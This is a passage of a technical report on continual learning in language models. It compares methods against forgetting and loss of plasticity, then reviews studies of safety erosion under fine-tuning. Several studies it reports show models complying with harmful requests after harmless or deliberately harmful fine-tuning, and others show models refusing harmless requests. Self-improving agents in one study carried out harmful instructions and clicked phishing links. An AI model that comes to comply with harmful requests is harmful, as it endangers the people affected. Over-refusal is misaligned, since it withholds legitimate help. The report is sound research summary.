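The assumption has some theoretical support. An RL update uses the same rates of change as the Fisher information, multiplied by a measure of reward, so weights with high Fisher information tend to move further. However, a weight can also move far because the reward keeps pushing it in one direction. Ranking weights by how far they move is certain to match ranking them by Fisher information only if such influences are similar for all weights. Luo and colleagues also prove a weaker guarantee, which requires only that a large enough share of the important weights move appreciably.

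They tested CPO on MRCL, their five-task benchmark, by adding it to the RL algorithm GSPO. The table gives the results for the 4-billion-weight model, with CPO protecting 2.5% of each matrix after each task.

| Method | Average just after each task (%) | Average at the end (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 |
| CPO with randomly chosen weights | 69.2 | 56.2 |
| CPO with a squared (L2) penalty | 69.7 | 57.4 |
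| CPO | 69.7 | 67.3 |

CPO learned almost as much as GSPO but lost only 2.4 points, while GSPO lost 14.1. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights barely helped, so the choice of weights matters. The form of the penalty matters too. A squared penalty pulls very weakly on a weight that has moved only a little, so many small changes can build up. An absolute penalty pulls equally hard however far the weight has moved, and it kept most protected weights almost still. Luo and colleagues report only one strength for each penalty, so a better-tuned squared penalty might narrow the gap.

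The benefit was smaller in the 2-billion-weight model, which finished at 53.8% with CPO and 49.9% with GSPO. It still lost 11.5 points after learning the tasks. In the 4-billion-weight model, the average score on 11 other benchmarks rose from 59.5% before training to 64.3%. But accuracy on one of them, RealworldQA, which tests understanding of everyday scenes, fell from 68.2% to 49.4%.

The developers ran all of these tests themselves, and none of the tests compares CPO with EWC, LoRA or replay. CPO starts with an empty list, so it gives no protection during the first task. To protect the assistant during its first update, the company's engineers would need checkpoints from before and after an earlier stage of training.

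### Keeping the outputs the same

Another approach lets the weights move freely but penalises changes in the model's behaviour. In 2016, Zhizhong Li and Derek Hoiem introduced learning without forgetting, a well-known version for image classifiers. Suppose a classifier that recognises animals must learn to recognise plants. Before the update, the developer runs it on the new plant photographs and records the probability it gives each animal. She then trains it to name the plants while still giving those animal probabilities. The recorded probabilities may be meaningless as descriptions of plants, but reproducing them helps preserve the part of the network that recognises animals.

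This is harder when the old and new tasks share an output. In the two-weight example with the inputs reversed, the old model outputs 0.5 for the new input, but the new target is 0. At strength 1, a penalty on changes to that output moves the weights to (0.25, 0.5), the same point where diagonal EWC stops. The new input doesn't involve w₂, so neither the penalty nor training on the new task changes it.

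In reinforcement learning, developers often use a similar penalty, known as a KL anchor. Training then aims to maximise

average reward − β · KL(new ‖ old),

where β sets the strength of the anchor. For each prompt, the best policy gives an answer y a probability proportional to

π_old(y | x) · exp( reward(y) / β ).

In the earlier example, the assistant gives a good short reply with probability 0.4, a good long one with probability 0.1 and a wrong one with probability 0.5. If good replies earn 1, wrong ones earn 0 and β is 0.5, the formula multiplies the weight of each good reply by e², about 7.4. The new probabilities are about 0.70, 0.18 and 0.12. Good short replies are still four times as likely as good long ones, but the assistant still gives a wrong reply 12% of the time. A smaller β would reduce the errors but move the policy further from the old one.

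The developer has to keep a copy of the old model and run it on the answers produced in training. The anchor usually applies only to prompts from the new task, which is its main weakness. It may stop the assistant from changing how it talks about leave without preserving its tables or its coding. Luo and colleagues got mixed results when they added an anchor to GRPO, which is consistent with this.

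Engineers can also apply the penalty to other prompts, such as the self-generated text that Marek and colleagues used, but this requires some of the same work as replay.

### Removing the harmful part of a step

Gradient projection changes the direction of each training step so that it has little effect on old answers. If u is a vector of length 1 that points along an old input, the training program replaces the new gradient g with

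g − (g · u) · u.

In the example with the inputs reversed, u is (1, 1)/√2 and the first new gradient is (0.5, 0). Removing the part along u leaves (0.25, −0.25), so the step lowers w₁ and raises w₂ by the same amount. The old answer stays at 1, and training ends at (0, 1), the solution that diagonal EWC did not reach. Here the projection has the same benefit as the full Fisher matrix but stores only one direction.

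A deep network needs a set of protected directions for each layer. A layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, so if every row of a change to the matrix is at right angles to an old input, the layer's response to that input stays the same. A network has too many old inputs to protect each one exactly, so developers usually protect only the main directions along which the inputs vary. Gobinda Saha and colleagues used this approach in *Gradient Projection Memory* (2021), and several later methods combine it with the adapters described below. Luo and colleagues point out that such methods add calculations and stored data that are awkward to fit into the training of very large models.

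The method can run out of directions for new updates. Two old tasks with inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) use every direction in the two-weight model, so projection would reduce any further update to zero, even if a different training method could find weights that suit all the tasks. Projection also blocks intended corrections. If the old and new questions about leave produce the same input to a layer, that layer can't learn to respond differently under the new rule.

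### Low-rank adapters

The methods so far restrict how the weights move. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes them and trains a small addition, called an adapter. If W is a frozen matrix with d rows and k columns, the model uses

W + s · A · B,

where A has d rows and r columns, B has r rows and k columns, and s is a fixed scale. The number r is the adapter's rank. B starts at zero, so the model's behaviour is unchanged at first. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 0.8% as many.

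The rank r also limits the change, because the adapter can respond to at most r independent directions in the layer's input. But training favours the directions that help most with the new task, and plain LoRA has no mechanism for avoiding those that old behaviour depends on.

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights, in a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights. They trained the model on either code or maths and measured its old skills with three tests of common sense and school science.

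After training on 20 billion tokens of Python code, a fully fine-tuned model solved 26.3% of a set of programming problems, and a model trained using LoRA with a rank of 256 solved 22.4%. The fully fine-tuned model averaged 54.5% on the old skills, and the LoRA model averaged 61.7%. When the researchers trained on worked programming answers instead, LoRA at rank 256 learned as much as full fine-tuning and forgot less. Lower ranks, which are more common in practice, learned less.

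LoRA had little advantage in maths. Models trained on maths text scored 29.3% on a set of school problems with full fine-tuning and 20.3% with LoRA, while their average scores on old skills late in training were almost the same, at 61.3% and 61.6%. Biderman and colleagues conclude that LoRA seems to offer the better trade-off for code and full fine-tuning the better one for maths. Raising LoRA's rank generally increased both learning and forgetting.

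To allow for this, *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) compared models that fitted the new task equally well. LoRA still forgot less in general, but it forgot more than full fine-tuning when the learning rate was high. *Least but not Last* (2026) also reports mixed results. In one comparison, LoRA had a higher forgetting score than full fine-tuning (6.6 against 5.3) at the same accuracy on the new task. In another, it had a lower forgetting score (0.4 against 2.7) and higher accuracy.

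The details of the adapter can matter more than the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning. In the first of those comparisons, a variant called OLoRA scored 26.8 for forgetting. Adapters that started from the middle-ranked components of the original matrix scored as low as 2.1 and learned the new task slightly better than plain LoRA.

*Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) combines LoRA with a penalty, similar to EWC, on changes to the adapter only. With plain LoRA, the model lost much of its earlier skill, and the penalty recovered about 4 percentage points. Stronger penalties made learning slower or less complete. The method needs sample data to estimate which changes would do harm, and a broader sample gave better protection.

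### A separate adapter for each task

Developers can also train a new adapter for every task and keep the earlier ones unchanged. Switching off an adapter restores the original model exactly, so training on one task can't damage another. If the assistant's new adapter for questions about leave produces fewer tables, the engineers can switch it off for all other requests.

The difficulty is then choosing the right adapter. A manager who asks for a table of leave rules needs both the new facts and the old formatting habit, but the model may still answer in prose when it uses the leave adapter. An adapter also can't use what the others have learned unless the developer combines them. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) add in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* that small adapters have limited room for new knowledge.

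### Updating a few memory slots

Lin and colleagues instead used a model with a large memory and changed only a tiny part of that memory at each step. They took a model with 1.3 billion weights and replaced one of its layers with a memory layer, a table of about a million slots. Each slot has a key and a value, both lists of trainable numbers. For each token, the layer finds the keys that best match its input and combines their values. Each token uses only a few slots, but some of those slots serve many purposes, such as grammar. Training every slot used for a new fact still caused catastrophic forgetting.

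Sparse memory fine-tuning therefore picks slots that the new material uses often and other text uses rarely. The training program first records which slots the model uses on 1,000 batches of general text. It then gives slot i the score

(share of the new batch's lookups that go to slot i) · ln( 1,001 / (nᵢ + 1) ),

where nᵢ is the number of general batches that used the slot. For a slot that every batch used, the logarithm is zero, so the score is zero too. For one that only nine batches used, the logarithm is 4.6. The program updates the highest-scoring slots and freezes everything else.

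The researchers taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, then measured its score on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions. The score fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, 71% after LoRA and 11% after sparse memory fine-tuning. The sparse method updated 500 memory slots per step and learned at least as many of the new facts as the other two. LoRA gave little protection in this test, even though the researchers had chosen its best settings.

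Lin and colleagues chose the best optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into steps, for each method, so the methods used different ones. Sparse memory fine-tuning still forgot less when all three used the same optimiser, and when the model learned from a stream of Wikipedia passages. But the model was learning facts in these tests, so they don't show whether the method can teach a new skill or preserve a habit such as refusing harmful requests. If the general text contains no refusals, the method may treat a slot that refusals depend on as free to change.

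The original method needs a model that already has a memory layer. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such layers to existing pretrained models. It reports that these models learned quickly from two sets of factual questions with minimal forgetting, while fully fine-tuned models learned little and became much worse at mathematical reasoning. It also tests choosing memory slots by KL divergence, which improved retention when the new material gave only a weak learning signal. The balance between learning and retention varied with the task.

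### Averaging checkpoints

Merging takes place after training. In its simplest form, the developer averages the old and new checkpoints, weight by weight:

w_merged = (1 − m) · w_old + m · w_new,

where m is the share given to the new checkpoint. She can test several values of m without training the model again.

In the two-weight example with the inputs reversed, ordinary training on the new task ends at (0, 0.5). Averaging this equally with the old weights, (0.5, 0.5), gives (0.25, 0.5), the same point that diagonal EWC and the output penalty reached. Changing the averaging weight m gives the same set of compromises as changing the strength of those penalties. No average of the two checkpoints can reach (0, 1), because that point isn't on the line between them.

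Merging two checkpoints can work well when the weights on the line between them also perform well. Pusch and colleagues found this for some of their agents, but it isn't guaranteed in a language model. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2024) found that averaging models reduced the forgetting caused by reinforcement learning from human feedback. Harmon and colleagues later examined a wider range of training stages and concluded that merging does not yet reliably reduce forgetting. Merging still takes little compute to try, but a developer has to test the merged model as thoroughly as any other update.

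### Costs and failures compared

Developers can combine these methods with each other or with replay. FOREVER, for example, combines replay with a penalty on weight changes. The table describes each method on its own.

| Method | What it stores | Extra cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | An importance and an old value for each weight | Gradient calculations on old data after each task | Weights need to change together, or confident answers hide their importance |
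| CPO | The previous checkpoint and a list of protected weights | Very little computation | The first update has no protection, and the weights that moved most may not be the important ones |
| Output penalty or KL anchor | The old model or its recorded answers | Running the old model on the training prompts | The prompts don't bring out the behaviour worth keeping |
| Gradient projection | The main directions of old inputs to each layer | Finding the directions and adjusting every step | No free directions remain, or the old answer itself must change |
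| LoRA | The frozen weights and a small adapter | Often longer training, but less memory than full fine-tuning | A low rank limits learning, or the adapter interferes with old behaviour |
| Separate adapters | One adapter per task | Choosing an adapter for each request | A request needs skills from several adapters |
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | A record of which slots general text uses | A model with memory layers | The general text doesn't exercise the behaviour worth keeping |
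| Merging | Both checkpoints | Testing different mixtures | No good solution lies between the checkpoints |

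## How much ability to learn does stability cost?

Most methods for protecting old behaviour have a setting for the strength of the protection, such as the size of a penalty or the share of replayed data in training. Stronger protection usually makes the model forget less but also learn less. A model that gets no further training forgets nothing, so a retention score means little without the score on the new task.

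### The frontier

A graph can show both scores by plotting each trained model as a point, with gain on the new task on the vertical axis and retention of old behaviour on the horizontal axis. Training one model at each of several settings gives a row of points, which usually slopes down to the right. A point lies on the frontier if no other point is at least as good on both axes and better on one.

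The two-weight model with the inputs reversed shows why comparing methods at a single setting can mislead. With EWC's diagonal penalty, the errors in the two answers always add up to 0.5. At a strength of λ = 4, the old answer is wrong by 0.1 and the new one by 0.4. At λ = 0.25, the old answer is wrong by 0.4 and the new one by 0.1. A method that left the old answer wrong by 0.3 and the new one by 0.1 would seem to forget more than EWC at λ = 4. But EWC needs λ = 0.25 to learn the new task equally well, and its old answer is then wrong by 0.4. The other method would therefore be better for anyone who needs that much learning.

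This is why Shenfeld and colleagues ran RL and imitation at many settings before comparing them. Two frontiers can also cross, and then one method is better for small updates and the other for large ones.

Luo and colleagues also plot gains on current tasks against changes on earlier ones. In their 4-billion-weight model, GRPO with a KL penalty learned more and forgot less than Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO. The penalised GRPO averaged 58.7% just after each task and then lost 6.5 points, while Dr.GRPO averaged 55.3% and lost 10.6. GSPO learned more than the penalised GRPO but also forgot more, so those two are harder to rank. Finding out how much GSPO forgets when it learns as little as the penalised GRPO would require further runs of GSPO with a lower learning rate or fewer steps.

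### Moving the anchor

A KL anchor slows learning by design. In the earlier example, an anchor of strength β = 0.5 let the assistant improve from 50% right answers to at most 88%. With rewards of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the best anchored policy multiplies the odds of a right answer by e^(1/β), which is about 7.4 here. The anchor therefore keeps accuracy furthest below 100% on tasks where the model starts out weakest. At the same β, a model that was right 5% of the time could reach only 28%.

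*Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes a long RL run at NVIDIA in which the KL penalty could dominate training and shrink the updates. To deal with this, the researchers periodically replaced the reference policy, the old policy to which the penalty ties the model, with a recent copy of the model. They also cleared the optimiser's stored state.

In the example, each such reset lets the odds of success rise by another factor of 7.4. Success goes from 5% to 28% in the first round, 74% in the second and 96% in the third. But if training finds the best policy each time, n rounds give the same policy as one round with an anchor n times weaker. Three rounds at β = 0.5 therefore end at the policy that one round at β ≈ 0.17 would reach from the original reference.

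Resetting the reference also builds the model's losses so far into the new reference. If the first round lowers the company assistant's use of tables from 0.9 to 0.8, the new reference holds it near 0.8. After several rounds the habit could be almost gone, even though no single round changed it much. Engineers who reset the reference can still keep the original checkpoint and measure drift from it.

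The NVIDIA team trained a reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights on maths, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, in eight successive runs. Scores on programming-contest problems dropped sharply when they extended the first run, but validation scores kept improving after they reset the reference and optimiser and continued with the same settings. The team reports final average gains of 14.7% in maths, 13.9% in coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Part of the puzzle gain came from learning the required answer format, which the original model had not followed.

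It is hard to say how much the new reference contributed, because later runs also changed the data, the reward and the number of answers per problem. The anchor's weight was only β = 0.0001, which by the formula above would barely restrict the best policy, so clearing the optimiser may have helped more than the new reference did. The tests covered only the kinds of task in the training data, so they don't measure what the model lost on other tasks.

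*Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) later used the technique, resetting the reference when a model must reason almost entirely in a new language. Results fell substantially without the reset and the KL penalty, but the researchers removed both together, so the same uncertainty remains.

### Networks that stop learning

A network can also become a poor learner when nothing limits how it changes. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) gave image classifiers a long series of easy tasks. Each task was to tell two categories of picture apart, such as cats and houses, after training on 1,200 examples. All the pairs came from the same 1,000 categories, so the tasks did not get harder.

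The networks classified up to 88% of the test images correctly on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, their accuracy was close to or below that of a linear network at every learning rate shown. Each score covered only the current task, so forgetting earlier tasks can't explain the drop.

In another test, the number of categories grew from five to 100, and the network kept training on the old ones. At first it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same pictures. After 40 categories it began to fall behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower.

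The effect was more severe in RL. A simulated ant-like robot learned to walk, then did worse and worse as the researchers changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps. Even with constant friction, its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps it failed in every attempt. An agent's behaviour changes its training data, so its learning task can change even when its environment doesn't.

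Dohare and colleagues found several changes inside these networks. Many units had gone dead, meaning that they output zero for every example. A unit of the usual kind does this when its total input is always negative, and the gradient for its incoming weights is then zero too, so training can't revive it. The remaining units had become more alike, which lowered the rank of the activations, roughly the number of independent patterns in them. A hundred units that always rise and fall together give the next layer no more information than one would.

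The weights had also grown. This can slow learning in a network with normalisation layers, where often only the direction of a set of weights affects the output. A sideways step of 0.1 turns a set of weights of length 1 by 5.7°, but one of length 10 by only 0.6°.

### Replacing little-used units

Keeping the weights small with a penalty prevented much of the decline. In the walking robot, however, the penalty left the weights so small that the agent could not commit to good behaviour. Dohare and colleagues got better results from continual backpropagation, which replaces a few little-used units during ordinary training. It scores each unit by

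|output| × (sum of the sizes of its outgoing weights),

averaged over recent updates. At intervals, the program takes the lowest-scoring unit in a layer, gives it new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero. It then leaves the new unit alone for a while, because a unit with no outgoing weights would otherwise score lowest again. In the test with growing categories, the program replaced about one unit in the last layer every 200 updates, and the network lost no plasticity. With a slight penalty on large weights as well, the robot kept improving on the constant floor.

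The new unit doesn't affect the network's answers at first, because its outgoing weights are zero, but the old unit's contribution disappears. Losing that contribution matters little if the old unit rarely did anything, unless those rare occasions were important. In the running average, an output from 500 updates ago counts less than 1% as much as a current one. A unit that the company assistant uses only to refuse harmful requests could therefore score almost zero during training on leave rules, and the program might replace it. Neither image test would have revealed such a loss, because one scored the network only on the current task and the other kept training it on old categories.

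Larger resets are riskier. Some RL researchers periodically erase the whole network and retrain it from stored experience. According to *AltNet* (2025), this causes sharp drops in performance. Han, Park and colleagues (2026) write in *FIRE* that an aggressive reset erases useful knowledge, while a cautious one restores little plasticity. They trained a small GPT model on one set of text and then on a broader one. The model did worse when they erased all its weights in between than when they left them alone, even though it had already lost some plasticity.

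Han and colleagues' method replaces each weight matrix with the nearest one whose columns have length 1 and lie at right angles to each other. For example, a layer that multiplies one direction in its input by 3 and another by 0.1 would then multiply both by 1. This makes the weak direction usable again without starting from random weights. In their image tests, accuracy dipped only slightly after the replacement, and the method beat ordinary training in language and RL too. But they assume the developer still has the old data, so their results don't show how much the network would forget without it.

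They also found that continual backpropagation and similar methods did poorly on their image tests, contrary to Dohare and colleagues' results. This may be because these methods improve a network's fit to new training examples more than its performance on unseen ones. In *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Juliani and Ash (2024) found that several remedies that had worked in other settings did not help RL agents that learn only from fresh experience, and that some did harm.

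Restoring plasticity does not prevent forgetting either. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that using a different type of unit in the network helped game-playing agents keep learning, but they still overwrote what they had learned before.

### Does size protect language models?

*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) looked for the same decline in GPT-style models with 5 to 314 million weights, not counting embeddings. The models trained on eight languages in turn, 5 billion tokens each, and then repeated the cycle. After every cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, recorded how quickly its error fell, and discarded the copy.

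Training on other languages at first helped the larger models to learn Vietnamese, but every model eventually began to get worse at it. The point at which this happened followed

T = 0.000013 · P^0.83,

where T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks of training and P is the number of weights. Doubling the size of the model therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. For a model with a billion weights, the formula gives 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. This roughly agrees with earlier work by Springer and colleagues, who found that models of that size became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens. But it extrapolates to a model three times larger than any in the experiment.

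The effect was much milder than in the image classifiers. T marks the point where more training stops helping the model learn Vietnamese, and a model just past T may still learn it faster than it did after the first cycle. The decline was small enough that differences between the training languages often hid it. It also appeared in small models trained on all eight languages together, so abrupt changes of task are not the only cause.

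The internal signs of lost plasticity were unreliable. Over 95% of the units in one layer of the 53-million-weight model were nearly inactive, but the 12-million-weight model lost the most plasticity, even though its share of inactive units stopped rising after the fifth cycle. In the 106-million-weight model, the average size of the weights fell for 12 cycles while its learning got worse. Operators should therefore test directly whether a model can still learn, by training copies of old and new checkpoints on the same unfamiliar material.

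A weekly update on company documents uses far fewer than 5 billion tokens, so this kind of decline probably isn't the assistant's most urgent problem. A long RL run can stop improving much sooner, for a different reason.

### When the answers stop varying

RL needs variety in a model's answers. Entropy measures that variety:

H = −Σ π(y | x) · ln π(y | x).

An assistant that chooses between a table and prose with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 has an entropy of 0.67 nats. Its entropy falls to 0.33 nats at 0.9 and 0.1, and to zero if it always chooses the table. Rewarding successful answers makes them more likely, which lowers entropy. The model then tries fewer alternatives and finds fewer new successes, so training concentrates on an even narrower set of answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes this feedback loop, and *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy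 Flow Optimization* (2026) notes that studies of GRPO-style training consistently report a rapid fall in entropy.

As the right approach to a problem becomes rare, fewer groups of answers contain a success for GRPO to reinforce. If the probability of that approach in each answer falls from 0.1 to 0.001, the chance that a group of 16 includes it falls from 81% to under 2%.

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) identifies three influences on the fall in entropy: the variety of the training problems, the reuse of answers from an older policy, and the clipping threshold, which limits how far an update can change a probability. With a limit of 20%, a token's probability can rise from 0.01 to only 0.012 in one round, so rare choices recover slowly. The NVIDIA team raised the upper limit to 40%. They found that sampling more randomly only delayed the collapse,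 while the higher limit and a small KL penalty each reduced it, so in this case the penalty helped the model keep learning.

A model with low entropy may still have plasticity, meaning that its network can learn quickly from answers someone else supplies. Engineers could check this by fine-tuning a copy on examples. But RL can also stop the model from producing the successes that RL needs to learn from. According to *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025), training tends to reinforce solutions to problems the model can solve at the start, and the resulting interference can shrink the set of problems it can solve at all.

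### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

Part of the trade-off comes from the method. In the two-weight model, the tasks do not conflict, and the full Fisher penalty gets both answers right at any strength. Diagonal EWC, however, can reduce one error only by increasing the other.

Results with CPO suggest that the same can happen in a language model. A model with 4 billion weights avoided most of the forgetting that GSPO caused and still learned almost as much. This result comes from a single benchmark, and the smaller model still forgot a good deal with CPO. Even so, if another method can largely avoid the trade-off, it can't come from the tasks alone.

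Some kinds of stability even improve learning. *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn* (Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) links loss of plasticity to churn, which occurs when training on some inputs changes the network's outputs for others. The analysis uses a matrix of the dot products between the output gradients of every pair of inputs. If two inputs have gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1), the matrix has rank 2, and training can change either output alone. If both gradients are (1, 1), the rank is 1 and the outputs always change together.

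As agents learned one task after another, the rank fell and churn grew. Tang and colleagues extended Tang and Berseth's penalty on churn to sequences of tasks, and agents trained with it learned better than those trained with rival methods in most of 24 environments. *Mitigating Plasticity Loss through Architectural Design in Continual Learning* addresses the same two symptoms with a layer that combines a fixed path with a learned one. Wołczyk and colleagues' robot arm also learned more when a penalty preserved its old skills, because it needed them for the later stages of the task.

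Other conflicts are real, such as those between the old and new leave rules, or between English and Spanish in Marek and colleagues' heavily trained small models. A learner may also lack the information to find a solution that exists. Storing that information or replaying old data can improve both scores but takes memory and computation, so a frontier is meaningful only for a stated budget.

Developers who still have the old data can train a model on all the tasks together to estimate how much of the conflict between retaining old tasks and learning new ones comes from their method. In the *FOREVER* experiments, joint training scored about 6 points more than the best sequential method, so the model's limits did not cause that gap. If joint training also falls short of separate models for each task, the model may lack capacity, or training may have failed to find a solution that the network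 could represent.

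## Do safety behaviours erode under ordinary updates?

The comparisons above mostly measure skills such as maths and navigation. A model can keep those skills and still become more willing to help with a harmful request. Refusals are especially vulnerable because ordinary training data, like the company's documents about leave, rarely includes requests the model should refuse. They can fade just as the tables did, and the engineers are less likely to notice because employees ask for tables every day but may not make a harmful request all year. A test on leave rules wouldn't include one either.

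The new data may also push the model towards compliance, since nearly every example in a typical training set shows a model doing what the user asked. Even a sensible correction can have this effect, such as training an assistant to explain how to kill a frozen process on a server after it wrongly refused. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) trains models on harmless requests that they had refused at first, and examines when this makes them comply with harmful ones too. It also describes earlier work by He and colleagues, who selected harmless examples whose activations or gradients resembled those of harmful ones. Training on these examples weakened safety, as the dot product of the gradients would suggest.

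Honesty may be vulnerable in the same way, but there is less evidence about it. Jin and colleagues' model got worse on a truthfulness benchmark. That benchmark tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, not whether it will deceive.

### Harmless data, weaker refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained two chat models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, for one pass on Alpaca or Dolly, two public sets of everyday instructions and answers. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests, and GPT-4 scored the replies from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. After training on Alpaca, the share of replies scored 5 rose from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama 2. Training on Dolly raised the share by 19 percentage points in GPT-3.5 Turbo and 12 in Llama 2.

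A deliberate attack did far more damage, with ten harmful examples raising GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate to 88.8%. With harmless data, higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the loss of safety worse, and requests about malware and fraud got through more often than most others. Mixing 250 examples of refusals into the Alpaca dataset lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, but 1,000 examples worked no better.

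The effect also appears in newer models. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training with LoRA on school maths problems substantially weakened safety in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, though less than harmful data did.

### Three updates in a row

In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on code, German summaries and science questions, one after another, in all six possible orders. They counted how many of 240 harmful requests each model complied with. The compliance rate rose in every order, on average from 52.1% to 68.7% in Mistral and from 5.8% to 33.5% in Llama.

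The effect of a dataset depended on what the model had been trained on before. When Llama was trained on science questions first, its rate rose only to 10.4%, but when they came last, the final rate averaged 47.7%. A developer therefore can't clear a dataset for all later updates by testing it once on the original model. The rate also fell after some updates. In one order, Mistral's dropped from 72.9% to 57.9% after the third task, though it stayed above its starting level.

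The researchers then added 500 stored examples to the 5,000 for each task: 350 harmful requests and 150 harmless ones that could be mistaken for harmful. One method, exposure, trained the model to refuse the harmful requests and answer the harmless ones well. The other, distillation, trained it to match the original model's scores for each possible next token. The table gives averages over three of the orders. They measured over-refusal on a difficult set of harmless requests that look dangerous.

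| Training | Mistral, harmful requests answered (%) | Mistral, harmless requests refused (%) | Llama, harmful requests answered (%) | Llama, harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1 | 13.0 | 5.8 | 72.4 |
| New tasks only | 69.6 | 3.9 | 38.3 | 11.1 |
| With exposure | 1.0 | 66.4 | 1.2 | 77.2 |
| With distillation | 46.7 | 18.1 | 4.9 | 74.9 |
| With both | 7.1 | 60.5 | 1.4 | 72.3 |

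Training on the new tasks alone made both models more willing to answer. Llama answered most of the harmless requests it had previously refused. Exposure almost eliminated harmful answers, but it made Mistral refuse two-thirds of the difficult harmless requests. Distillation kept each model close to its original behaviour, including its faults, so Mistral still answered nearly half of the harmful requests. In two training orders, making half of Mistral's stored examples harmless reduced over-refusal by 11 to 15 points but raised compliance with harmful requests by 1 to 6 points.

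Scores on the three tasks were similar under every method, so an engineer who looked only at those scores would have missed these differences. The researchers also tracked the direction in the network's activations that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. This measurement was misleading too, because exposure rotated the direction further from its original position than distillation did, yet produced fewer harmful answers.

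### When safety holds

Not every study finds lasting damage. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion weights on five harmless datasets. They tested the models on 1,840 harmful questions after each of five passes through each dataset. Harmful answers generally became more common in the first two passes, then declined. By the last pass, when accuracy on the new task was generally highest, the two largest models were on average about as safe as before training. A Qwen model with 4 billion weights was safer, and only the smallest Llama was less safe.

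Qi and colleagues' main results came after a single pass, so the studies may disagree partly because they measured at different points in training. The cause of the recovery is unknown. Qi and colleagues found that more passes did not necessarily make a model more harmful, and suggested that an overtrained model gets worse at answering harmful requests. If so, the later scores would partly reflect a loss of skill.

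Automatic judges can make the opposite mistake, treating a loss of skill as a loss of safety. After training on multiple-choice questions, a Qwen model replied to many harmful questions with a single character, and the judge labelled many of these replies unsafe. Such errors may have inflated the 48.7% harmfulness rate of one checkpoint after this training. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring the coherence of replies as well as their safety.

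Refusal rates have a different weakness, because a model can respond safely without refusing, for example by explaining why a plan is dangerous and suggesting where to get help. Between the first and fifth passes, the smallest Llama model gave fewer harmful answers even though it also refused less often. Results also depend on the choice of questions. After training on maths, the 8-billion-weight Llama looked safer than the original on one benchmark and less safe on another.

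Some training methods also seem to do less harm. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports that RL with automatically checked answers improved reasoning without weakening safety. This would fit the evidence that RL tends to keep a policy closer to its starting point. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) found no large safety losses after ordinary fine-tuning, and some Qwen models improved on one measure. In Llama, though, the answers it gave when it didn't refuse became more harmful. The researchers reversed much of this change by removing what looked like noise from the weight updates, with a method tuned only on capabilities.

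Other methods are designed specifically to preserve safety. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the loss of safety behaviours as catastrophic forgetting and applies continual-learning methods to it. According to Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, its version of distillation reduced harmful compliance after one task and kept the model useful, but made it refuse harmless requests more often than ordinary training did.

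SafeLoRA compares a model's weights before and after its original safety training, and uses the difference to restrict later updates. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that results varied by model and task. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on maths, SafeLoRA reduced harmful answers from 6.9% to 3.2% and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. In the Qwen model of the same size trained on science, it lowered accuracy and made harmful answers more common.

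### Agents that improve themselves

In those experiments, a person chose the training data. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied agents that generate their own data or experience. They use "misevolution" for harmful changes that arise as such an agent improves itself. They tested changes to the agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of steps it follows). Only changes to the weights alter the policy in the sense used here.

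To study changes to the weights, they tested models from a project called Absolute-Zero, which invent coding problems and learn by trying to solve them. All the models scored lower on safety tests after this training. When the researchers ran 200 training steps themselves and tested the model every ten steps, safety declined gradually. This seems to conflict with the finding that RL on checkable answers preserves safety, so a model that learns from its own attempts may still become less safe. But some of these runs started from base models, which had little safety training to lose.

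SEAgent, which operates a computer, showed a clearer loss. After training, it carried out harmful instructions it had previously refused and clicked on phishing sites it had previously avoided. In one Absolute-Zero model, a short round of safety training raised the share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the original level.

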